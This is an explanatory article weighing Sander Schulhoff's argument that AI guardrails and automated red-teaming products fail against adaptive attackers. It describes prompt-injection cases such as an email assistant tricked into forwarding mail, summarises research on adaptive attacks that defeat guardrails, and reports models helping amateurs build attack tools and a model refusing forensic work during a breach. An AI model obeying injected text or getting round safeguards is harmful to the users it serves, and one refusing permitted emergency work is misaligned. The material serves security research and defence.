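# Sander Schulhoff's critique of AI guardrails and the companies that sell them

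## What does Schulhoff say is wrong with the AI security industry?

Sander Schulhoff is an AI researcher who runs HackAPrompt, a competition in which people try to trick AI models into misbehaving. In 2025 he argued that the AI security industry's two main products, guardrails and automated red teaming, do not stop a determined attacker, and that the companies buying them end up overconfident. A guardrail filters what goes into and comes out of an AI model. Automated red teaming uses software to attack a model and find where it fails.

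Schulhoff's fullest written statement of the argument is his newsletter post *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He made the same case on Lenny's Podcast on 21 December 2025, in a 90-minute conversation with the host, Lenny Rachitsky, titled *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*. The episode's page links to the post. He had appeared on the podcast once before, in June 2025, in *AI prompt engineering in 2025*, which dealt mostly with how to write good instructions for AI models and turned to security in its second half.

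Schulhoff's criticism is of firms that sell AI security software to other businesses. He distinguishes them from the laboratories that build the leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The attacks

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, replies to text with text. Its maker trains it to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a user's attempt to make it comply with them anyway. A harmless example would be someone alone with a chatbot who gets it to write a rude limerick after it had refused.

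When businesses offer customers an application built on a language model, a developer has usually written standing instructions for it, called the developer's prompt, and the application adds each customer's text to them. Prompt injection is text that makes such an application disregard its developer's or user's instructions and follow an attacker's. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bot meant only to translate English into Spanish, which prints a taunt instead of a translation because of what a user types. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that a language model has no built-in way to tell an administrator's guidelines from a user's request or any other input, so it treats them all in much the same way.

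In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places the text in material that the AI reads, such as an email or a web page. Schulhoff imagines an email assistant whose owner asks it to go through the day's messages and forward anything operational to a chief of staff. One message, sent by a stranger, contains instructions to forward mail to the stranger, and the assistant follows them. If it also carries out the original request, the owner sees nothing wrong. Such an assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that can take actions, such as sending email or running code, as well as produce text. Schulhoff's worries about the future are mostly about agents, since a tricked chatbot can only say things.

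Researchers distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection in different ways. Schulhoff calls an attack prompt injection if there is a developer's prompt to override, whatever the output, and a jailbreak if the attacker faces only the model. (He used to think of jailbreaking as one kind of prompt injection, as he recalls in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*.) *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, instead classifies attacks by whose intentions they defeat. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a bad actor works against the user. The email case is prompt injection under both definitions. The translation bot is harder to classify because it has a developer's prompt but nobody has attacked its user, so under the paper's definition it looks closer to a jailbreak. A buyer who compares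 two vendors' scores for stopping "prompt injection" may therefore be comparing defences against different things.

### The products and how vendors sell them

A guardrail is a separate filter, usually a language model, that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Schulhoff said on Lenny's Podcast in December that companies usually install two, one on the input and one on the output. The first checks the user's message and blocks harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, before the main model can answer. Some harmful requests get past it, so the second checks the main model's answer and withholds anything harmful.

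In security, red teaming means playing the attacker against one's own side. Automated red teaming uses software to generate attack prompts, try them on a model and refine them until they make the model misbehave. The customer gets a collection of prompts that worked and the model's responses, such as hate speech, disinformation or information about weapons. In theory, the red teaming product finds the failures and the guardrail product then blocks them.

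Schulhoff's main technical complaint is that vendors earn their high scores on static tests, which use a fixed list of known attack prompts. These tests leave out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the particular defence behaves. Vendors and researchers usually measure adversarial robustness, or how well a model or system withstands deliberate attempts to trick it, by the attack success rate. This is the share of attacks, or of attacked test cases, in which the attacker gets what they wanted. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, the rate is 1% and a vendor can claim to stop 99%, but that figure depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose.

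In Schulhoff's account of a sale, the chief information security officer of a large company keeps hearing that prompt injection and jailbreaking are serious problems, and contacts a vendor. The vendor runs its automated red teaming tool against the models the company has deployed and reports that they can be made to give customers bad advice or produce hate speech. When the officer asks what to do, the vendor offers a guardrail that it claims will catch almost every attack, and the officer signs a large contract. In Schulhoff's view, the officer has not learned that the same tool would have drawn similar outputs from practically any model on the market, including the one the company's competitors use.

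Schulhoff calls this account "somewhat speculative" and names no vendor, customer or contract to support it. In the December interview he said that most AI security companies sell both of the products he criticises. Mindgard, for example, lists both automated red teaming and a "runtime protection" product that identifies and responds to attacks as they happen, on the page of its post *Cursor 0day*. But a firm can have good reasons to sell a test and a remedy together, as opticians do with eye tests and glasses, and a product list doesn't show that vendors use the test to frighten customers into buying the remedy.

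### His work before the critique

Schulhoff came to security from prompt engineering, which means writing instructions that get good results from AI models. As a computer science student at the University of Maryland, he turned a college writing assignment into an online guide to the subject, according to AI Engineer's speaker biography, *Sander Schulhoff*. According to a biography from NPLI (2024), a leadership programme at Harvard, the guide dates from October 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and his courses have trained over three million people. The guide grew into Learn Prompting, an education company he founded with Fady Yanni.

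HackAPrompt followed in 2023. Schulhoff and colleagues wrote ten challenges modelled on real applications, such as a translator, a story generator and a question-answering tool. Contestants chose one of three language models and tried to make the application print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers picked those goals so that a program could check each attempt and nobody had to produce anything harmful. Shorter attacks scored higher. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for $37,500 in prizes. The organisers had followed the best practice of the time and believed their prompts were robust, but contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

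The contest produced over 600,000 attack prompts, the figure that Schulhoff cites most often, and the resulting paper won the Best Theme Paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Most of those prompts failed. Of the roughly 560,000 that people tried in the contest's practice area, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of the roughly 42,000 that they thought good enough to submit formally. The 2023 contest is also not direct evidence about the products he now criticises, because its defences consisted of the wording of the contest's own prompts and, in some challenges, a filter on particular words. His evidence about guardrails comes from later competitions and from the 2025 paper he wrote with Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That paper names him as one of its main contributors.

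HackAPrompt has since become a company that runs contests in which members of the public attack AI models, and it does research with the laboratories that build them. Schulhoff's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* advertised a second edition with $500,000 in prizes. By the end of 2025, he put the community at more than 50,000 members and called it the largest of its kind in the world. A co-sponsor of a contest run by Gray Swan, a rival organiser, makes a similar claim in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes that contest as the largest AI red teaming challenge to date.

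### What changed between June and December 2025

Schulhoff had already rejected guardrails by June, when he was asked on Lenny's Podcast which common defences fail. He named warnings written into the developer's prompt and then guardrails, which he said had a very limited effect against a motivated attacker. He added, "They just don't work." He explained that the guardrail is often a weaker model than the one it protects, so an attacker can find text that the main model can interpret and the guardrail cannot. He said this was one reason he was not building guardrails himself, although many startups were.

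The rest of what he said in June was milder. He said developers could mitigate prompt injection but never solve it, and he thought two kinds of training were particularly effective. In the first, safety-tuning, a developer trains the model on many malicious prompts until it refuses them. In the second, a developer trains a model so narrowly on a single task that it can do little else. He also said that prompt injection was not quite an important problem yet, and that most of the incidents in the news resulted from ordinary security failures. He thought the real fix would have to come from the AI laboratories, not from an outside company with a better guardrail.

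By December, Schulhoff had gone from criticising one weak defence to criticising the whole industry. He now considered automated red teaming, like guardrails, not worth paying for. He had the joint study as evidence, and on Lenny's Podcast he called vendors' claims to catch everything "a complete lie". He said he would not deploy a guardrail himself and predicted that the vendors' revenue would dry up, perhaps within six months. He was also gloomier about defence in general. He saw no meaningful progress against jailbreaks and prompt injection since their discovery, and his advice to companies no longer included the training methods he had recommended in June. He had also come to see the problem as urgent because businesses were starting to deploy agents.

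### The limits of the charge, and his own interests

In December, Schulhoff blamed the problem on lack of knowledge more than malice, though he allowed that there might be "a little malice". He said that vendors and buyers both carry over habits from ordinary software security, where a programmer who fixes a bug can be nearly certain that it is gone. He argues that a flaw in an AI model almost certainly remains after someone tries to fix it.

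In the same interview, Schulhoff said that people who work at these companies had told him of fabricated statistics and of products that fail in languages other than English. Fabrication is hard to reconcile with the charitable reading that the companies are ignorant. He is more careful in writing, where he reports insiders' complaints of "poor/misleading evaluations" and of heavy reliance on results in English. He names neither the insiders nor their employers, so outsiders can't check either version, and the milder one seems safer to rely on.

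He also has no objection to a good part of the market. He sees value in tools that monitor AI systems, help a company comply with regulation, or keep track of which AI systems it is running. He sees some possible use for very specific guardrails too, such as a filter that keeps a company's chatbot from discussing competitors. He told Rachitsky that he was something of an expert in attacking AI systems but would not call himself one in defending them, least of all at the level of the model. By his own account, then, his evidence that people can break guardrails deserves more weight than his opinions about what would work better.

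Schulhoff has a commercial interest in this critique, which he does not hide. His post ends with an advertisement for a live course on AI red teaming and security, a self-paced version, and a certification exam. He says the live course has taught more than 1,000 professionals. HackAPrompt also sells private red teaming engagements, workshops and advice to large companies. His first advice to worried companies in the post is to hire an expert or retrain their security staff, and he refers them to the course for this. When Rachitsky said that a course is not software and that Schulhoff was not out to scare people into buying things, Schulhoff replied that he wanted to scare them into not buying. Still, a company that cancels its guardrail contract on his advice has money to spend on training and expertise, both of which he sells. His contests also depend on human attackers, whom he rates above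 the automated tools that the vendors sell.

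## Can a guardrail stop a determined attacker?

Schulhoff argues that there are too many possible attacks to test, that vendors' tests make their products look better than they are, that guardrails do not deter attackers, and that even the best laboratories have not solved the problem. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### The number of possible prompts

Schulhoff puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeros, and counts each as a possible attack. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the number of possible prompts of a given length is the model's vocabulary size raised to the power of that length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (10^5) and prompts of 200,000 tokens, that gives (10^5)^200,000, or 10^1,000,000. A guardrail that stopped 99% of these would still let 10^999,998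 through. Schulhoff calculates that testing them all would take longer than the age of the universe.

The arithmetic is right, but a tester can estimate a guardrail's failure rate without trying every prompt, just as pollsters can estimate support without questioning every voter. If 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts get past the guardrail, the true rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence, whether the prompts came from a pool of a million or of 10^1,000,000. So Schulhoff misidentified the problem when he said on Lenny's Podcast that vendors test too few attacks for their 99% to be statistically significant. Almost all possible prompts are gibberish that no attacker would send. Buyers want to know how the guardrail will handle the prompts that attackers will actually try, and nobody can sample those in advance. Schulhoff also makes this better argument in his post, where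 he complains that vendors test with prompts that people wrote to attack other models.

Even a guardrail that really did stop 99% of attacks would protect a company less than it seems to. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that n tries all fail is 0.99^n. An attacker then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. Real tries are not independent, so the actual chance is lower for someone who keeps resending a blocked prompt and higher for someone who learns from each refusal.

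Limits on attempts help the defender. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a service closes an account after five tries, an attacker with one account has about a 5% chance of succeeding, but one with twenty accounts has about a 63% chance. Such a limit does little against indirect prompt injection, because an attacker can send one email to each of 10,000 assistants and expect to trick about 100 of them.

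### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Schulhoff has much better evidence that static tests make guardrails look stronger than they are. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 recent defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose from four families of attack and adapted each attack to the defence. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a prompt would help. In the reinforcement learning attacks, the researchers trained an attacking model on the scores that its own prompts earned. In the search attacks, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth family consisted of attacks by people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most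 of the defences.

Four of the 12 defenses were guardrails: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. The researchers tested them in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent does a task for its user while reading material that contains an attacker's text. The search attack counted as a success if it found a text within 800 tries that made the agent carry out the attacker's task. The results below are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

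| Guardrail | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The paper's main text gives "above 90%" for the first three guardrails. The medians exclude cases in which the search failed. PIGuard blocked attacks best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many user tasks as an unguarded one.

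The results for another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, show how misleading a static test can be. With no guardrail, the fixed attack succeeded in 0% of cases and the adaptive search in 75%. A vendor could therefore put a useless filter around GPT-5 Mini, run the static test and report a perfect score. PIGuard lowered the adaptive search's success rate to 49%, and Model Armor lowered it to 56%. The rate stayed at 75% with PromptGuard and was 81% with Protect AI's detector, which was tested on a somewhat smaller set of tasks. Two of the four guardrails gave some protection, but far less than a buyer would expect from a product advertised as 99% effective.

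The researchers also compared people with software on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the software succeeded on 69%. But this compares a crowd, often of hundreds, with a single run of the software. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the software.

Schulhoff's account on the podcast is more dramatic than the paper's. He said that people broke every defence in maybe 10 to 30 attempts, and that automated systems needed a couple of orders of magnitude more and succeeded in perhaps 90% of situations. The paper mentions 50 queries for its best participant. Its appendix gives the share of people's submissions that succeeded against Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard, from 32.5% down to 0.0% depending on the model. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 20 submissions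 on average for one success, which fits his range, but at 1% the average is 100. When the automated search succeeded, it typically needed tens of tries, not the thousands his account implies. His 90% resembles the paper's headline result across all the defences, but in the direct comparison with people the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

The study is a limited test of what companies buy. The search attack had access to each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary attacker usually would not. The researchers also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computing that took. Of the four filters, only Model Armor is a proprietary product. The other three are classifiers of a similar, published design, so the paper does not directly test most of the commercial guardrails that Schulhoff criticises. The competition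 partly answers the objection about scores, since its participants got through without knowing which defences they faced.

The paper describes filters as "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Schulhoff, who co-wrote the paper, was considerably more critical in interviews two months later. The paper's position is also compatible with the vendors' argument that a guardrail is worth having as one layer among several.

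### Whether guardrails put attackers off

Schulhoff writes that guardrails do not make attackers give up. In his live contests, people kept going even if a guardrail made them take a bit longer. If guardrails did deter attackers, an imperfect one might still be worth buying.

The 2025 competition supports his view that guardrails add little work for attackers. For two of the guardrails, its organisers ran the same challenge with and without the filter on six model settings each. In nine of the 12 pairs, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. A filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the differences probably reflect who attempted which challenge, but a serious obstacle should have shown up in the figures. The filters did hinder the attack software, raising its median number of tries with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to between 21 and 46, but a program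 can make that many extra tries easily.

Contests are a poor place to study deterrence, however, because the entrants wanted to break the systems, could win prizes and faced no penalty for trying. Schulhoff's evidence therefore covers attackers who have already decided to persist. It does not cover people such as a bored customer who wants to embarrass a shop's chatbot and may well stop at the first refusal.

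### What the laboratories have managed

Schulhoff's remaining argument is that if the best researchers at the best-funded companies cannot solve adversarial robustness, engineers at an ordinary business have no chance. This is persuasive if "solve" means stopping every attack. But a defence that falls well short of that can still make attacks slow and expensive, and the best example comes from one of those companies.

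Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guardrails for its Claude models. They target a narrow class of material, chiefly information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written list of what is and is not allowed. Schulhoff conceded on the podcast that the classifiers had made it much harder to get such information out of Claude, but said a person could still do it in under an hour.

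*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak a prototype of Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then tested an improved version against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, a static test of the kind Schulhoff distrusts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them.

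The last test was a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions, on which participants spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Then four entrants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's count, 339 people passed the first question and four passed the last, so Schulhoff's "under an hour" may well be right for getting a single answer but far too low for finding a method that works every time. The demonstration favoured the attackers, because they learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

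A second generation followed in January 2026, a few weeks after the podcast. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a first check on all traffic that takes little computing and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor. These are a company's results for its own product, and its testers had the demanding target of getting detailed answers to all eight questions. But the testers were free to adapt, which is the kind of test Schulhoff asks for, and their results are hard to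 reconcile with a flat statement that guardrails do not work.

They help the vendors less. The low-compute first check reads the model's internal activity, which a firm selling a filter for somebody else's closed model cannot see. Weapons information is also easier to block than the actions an agent must avoid. Schulhoff points out that a developer can train a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but an email assistant has to send some emails and refuse to send others, and the difference may depend on who wrote the request.

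Anthropic has since extended the approach, launching cybersecurity classifiers with the model Claude Fable 5 and drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

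### A proof that no guardrail is perfect

There is also a mathematical argument that guardrails must always have gaps. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

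Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker that tries to verify statements about forbidden prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. One statement the checker might try to verify is that no computer program of n bits or fewer can print a particular forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, someone could write a program that searches all prompts and possible proofs and prints the first prompt for which the statement is verified. Besides a fixed set of instructions, this program has to contain only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n the program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. Because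 of this contradiction, the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt when n is large, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it. A further theorem extends the result to real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. The step from the theorem to guardrails is questionable, because the fact that the checker cannot prove is about how short a program could print the prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without proving that. For example, a filter that blocked every message would stop every attack. The conclusion is still plausible for a guardrail that has to let ordinary messages through, and it fits what Nasr and colleagues found by experiment.

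The proof does not show how hard it is to find a prompt that gets past a guardrail. It applies equally to a guardrail that attackers break in ten minutes and one that lasts ten years. Vassilev himself notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method, and that updating the rules makes their work harder because old attacks may stop working.

In June 2026, NIST drew practical advice from the paper, recommending that organisations continually search for new attack prompts, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. NIST starts from the same premise as Schulhoff, that no guardrail is perfect, but recommends better-maintained guardrails and more red teaming.

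### His forecast, and an email assistant that kept its secret

In December 2025 Schulhoff predicted no significant progress in solving adversarial robustness over the following year. Apart from the new classifiers, the most striking evidence against this prediction is an informal experiment with an email assistant.

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and a file of secrets, and invited readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to make it reveal them. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of instructions telling it never to disclose the file and never to obey certain kinds of request in an email. Irarrázaval reports in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that after three days it had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders and leaked nothing. By June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts,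 still with no leak. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this surprising in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026).

Those 6,000 emails were not a random sample of attacks. If they had been, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Irarrázaval writes that the attacks were mostly one-shot messages, and considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. The agent's inbox was also unusual because nearly everything in it was an attack. After a few hundred emails, the agent began skipping messages as probable prompt injections, and it recorded in its notes that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant with a normal inbox would have less reason for suspicion, and its owner would not want it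 to skip mail.

The experiment is relevant to prompt-based defences, in which the developer writes warnings into the model's instructions. It did not involve a purchased guardrail, so it is no evidence for the vendors' products. Schulhoff calls prompt-based defences "the worst of the worst defenses" and says that they failed completely in his 2023 competition. The 2025 paper's results mostly support him. The paper reports tests of two such defences against prompt injection in AgentDojo, one of them a technique that Schulhoff himself had written up in 2024. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded in 99% of cases against one defence and 95% against the other, compared with 100% against the undefended model. With GPT-5 Mini, though, one of the two lowered the success rate from 75% to 47%, so his dismissal is a little too sweeping.

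Irarrázaval credits both the instructions and the strength of the model. Nobody ran the same agent without the instructions, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Willison gives the model more credit. He writes that the laboratories' efforts to train models to resist prompt injection do seem to be making such attacks much harder, and notes that OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the model's testing, has a short section on this work.

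Schulhoff's forecast has therefore held up only if "solving" means guaranteeing that a model or a guardrail will resist the next attack, which nobody can yet do. The best-defended systems have become harder to attack, which he had said was barely happening. Willison still advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed.

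## How does the industry defend guardrails and automated red teaming?

No vendor seems to have replied to Schulhoff by name. Several have published arguments that in effect answer him, but they wrote them for customers, and at least one did so before his December interview. Vendors' web pages show how they justify their products but are poor evidence that the products work. Even so, some vendors concede much of what he says.

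### One layer among several

The usual defence of guardrails is that they are a cheap way to stop the most obvious attacks. On this view, a filter that stops a bored customer is worth having even if an expert can get past it, and it at least takes the expert some time. IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, says guardrails are popular for a similar reason, because companies can add them fairly easily and they deal quickly with obvious problems.

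The industry also argues that nobody should rely on a guardrail alone. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* calls guardrails "a valuable layer of defence" for companies that choose and install them carefully. Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails* makes the same point, and recommends that researchers test guardrails inside real applications against motivated attackers.

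A second layer of defense adds less protection the more often it fails in the same cases as the first. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1), but if they miss the same attacks, the figure stays at 10%. Two filters trained on similar collections of known attacks probably miss many of the same ones. A filter and a restriction on what the AI can do are less likely to fail together, since an assistant that cannot send email cannot forward anything to a stranger, even if an attack gets past the filter.

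Schulhoff answers the deterrence argument by saying that contestants in his competitions kept going, but this applies only to people who were already determined. When Rachitsky asked on Lenny's Podcast whether a company might as well install every guardrail it could to make attacks harder, Schulhoff said this was impractical, because a team with so much to manage might spend 90% of its time on security and 10% on the product. Even if guardrails worked decently, he would want only one. This is a good argument against stacking filters, but not against combining one filter with other kinds of protection, and he favours those other kinds himself.

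He also argues that guardrails make their buyers overconfident, and several vendors agree. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) warns that guardrails alone create "a false sense of security". But the harm would come from customers' beliefs about the product, and a customer who knew that a filter stopped only crude attacks could use it safely. Schulhoff has no figures on whether companies with guardrails take more risks, but Rachitsky described one suggestive case on the podcast. A researcher tricked the AI agents of ServiceNow, a business software company, into altering database records and sending emails while the product's own protection against prompt injection was switched on.

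### The cost of false alarms

Guardrails block some harmless requests by mistake, though arguments about them usually concern the attacks they miss. Because nearly all requests are harmless, the mistaken blocks can far outnumber the attacks stopped. Suppose a company's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile, and its guardrail catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The guardrail stops 99 attacks and blocks 9,999 harmless requests. Only about one blocked request in a hundred is an attack, so an employee who reviews them will soon stop expecting to find one.

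With these numbers, the guardrail benefits the company only if the average attack would have cost it more than about 101 times as much as the average wrongly blocked request. That seems unlikely for a shop's chatbot whose worst possible failure is an embarrassing screenshot. It is quite likely for an agent that can issue refunds, but such an agent also attracts the attackers who adapt. If they reduce the number of attacks the guardrail catches from 99 to 50, that threshold rises to about 200 times.

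At a lower false alarm rate of 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newest classifiers refused harmless requests, the same guardrail would block about 500 harmless requests, and one in six blocked requests would be hostile. Vendors tend to advertise their detection rates instead. Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* says some vendors report detecting 95–98% of attacks or more, and it encourages buyers to find out whether the tests behind those figures also counted false alarms.

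Output filters may raise fewer false alarms than input filters. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails on several AI platforms and found that the output filters rarely raised any. It attributed this largely to the models, which seldom write anything objectionable in reply to a harmless prompt. Unit 42 also found that some prompt injections got past the input filters, and that the output filters sometimes missed the harmful answers that resulted.

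A false alarm can also come during an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suffered a breach. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. The refusal came from safeguards built into the model, but a filter that a company buys can make the same mistake.

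### What real attackers did

Schulhoff's contests could not test the vendors' claim that safeguards stop casual attackers. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study that bears more directly on that claim. Its researchers collected prompt logs that malicious users, and possibly some legitimate security testers, had left on computers running AI coding tools. Talos uses "guardrails" to mean the safeguards that come with a model, so the study did not test the filters that vendors sell.

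Many of the people in the logs were amateurs, and most of them got what they wanted. Talos found no sophisticated evasion. One user with little grasp of programming persuaded a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use with it. The model supplied a working basic version before it started refusing, though it then kept refusing. Another user, who was after cryptocurrency, got refusals from one model, switched to another without safeguards, and finished the job there.

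This weakens the vendors' more modest claim. If amateurs can get past the safeguards of leading models without any special technique, safeguards may not stop even casual attackers. But the logs support the vendors' premise that many real attackers are unskilled, and they include some cases where safeguards hindered users. One apparent novice faced repeated requests from a model for proof of authorisation before it would test a company's systems. The person with the televisions had to keep arguing to get any help with repairs. A separate filter might have caught some of the requests that the models accepted, though Talos did not test this.

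The study probably makes safeguards look worse than they are. Talos does not give the number of users or the share of requests that the models refused, and anyone who gave up after one refusal would have left a short log that nobody would choose as a case study. The people it describes could also get help from any model. Someone trying to steal mail through a particular company's email assistant cannot switch to another one, so a refusal is more likely to stop them.

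### Is automated red teaming worth paying for?

Schulhoff complains that automated red teaming works too well. Nearly all language models share the transformer design and none withstands every attack, so the software always finds prompts that succeed. In his post, Schulhoff counts more than 2,000 automated red teaming systems, many of them free, and says that pretty much all of them work against any model or defence.

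He also thinks the findings are stale. Most customers use a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they cannot retrain it. Developers of red teaming tools often practise on these same models. Finally, he says that a vendor's guardrail would break if the vendor tested it with its own red teaming software.

That last argument weakens the case for guardrails but supports red teaming. A customer who ran the test before signing a contract would learn something valuable, and the joint study that Schulhoff relies on used attack software for this purpose.

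The industry's main reply is that a good test covers the customer's whole application. Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, distinguishes in its guide *LLM red teaming* between faults in a model and faults that appear only after a developer connects the model to data and other programs. Hate speech is a model fault, while application faults include a support assistant showing one customer another customer's records, or an agent letting a user run database commands without permission. Promptfoo says testers often concentrate on the application because most developers use an existing model and the greatest technical risks usually arise in the application.

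Faults of this kind are specific to the customer, who can often repair them. Schulhoff likes to say that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", and by that distinction a missing permission check is a bug that can be patched.

Promptfoo also recommends running the tests repeatedly. A team can rerun them whenever it changes its application, to catch faults that the change introduced or brought back, and after each repair, to check whether it worked. These comparisons are useful even though the software always finds something. If 3% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded last week and 12% succeed after an update, the update probably did some damage, though neither figure predicts how the application would fare against a new attacker. Promptfoo says a single round of tests costs from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

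Its main example is Clyde, a chatbot that the messaging service Discord launched in March 2023. Users soon jailbroke it. Discord's developers required an evaluation for every change to the prompt or workflow, and ran these evaluations with an early version of Promptfoo. Promptfoo gives no figures for how many faults this caught, so the example doesn't show how well the routine worked.

Schulhoff accepts more of this than the title of his post suggests. He writes that companies should red-team the systems they deploy, focusing entirely on where the AI model connects to other software, and that automated tools may be useful if customers use them "in specific ways". He objects to tests of the model alone, which he thinks make sense only for AI laboratories. So the two sides mostly disagree about what vendors deliver. In Schulhoff's account of a typical sale, the vendor shows the customer hate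 speech, while Promptfoo describes testing the whole application with its tools and guardrails in place. Neither offers evidence of which is more common, so a buyer would have to look at a sample report to see which kind of testing a vendor provides.

Schulhoff himself co-wrote *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper on improving and assessing automated red-teaming software, which the podcast's episode page links to. He can study the method and still object to how firms sell it, but the paper is harder to reconcile with the advice in his post that researchers outside the laboratories should stop working on new attacks, because everyone already knows that the models can be broken.

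One of those laboratories has decided that its customers need automated red teaming. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the company's tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. OpenAI already knew that its models can be tricked. Its announcement focuses on the risks of using agents in business, such as data leaks and the misuse of tools, and testing for these is close to the kind of testing that Schulhoff approves of.

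### Vendors who criticise guardrails

Some of the harshest criticism of guardrails comes from inside the industry. Mindgard reports that in its work for customers it has yet to see a guardrail that withstands attackers who adapt. It says vendors achieve high detection rates by testing on public collections full of well-known attacks and making sure their products do well on the major independent benchmarks, even if they have not trained on those benchmarks. Customers can run their own trials, but many lack the expertise and ask the vendor how to do it. Mindgard compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars performed well in the test and much worse on the road.

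Ismail Pelaseyed (2026), co-founder of the AI security firm Superagent, calls most guardrails on the market "security theater". He thinks the underlying idea is reasonable, but blames generic products that aren't tailored to the agent they protect.

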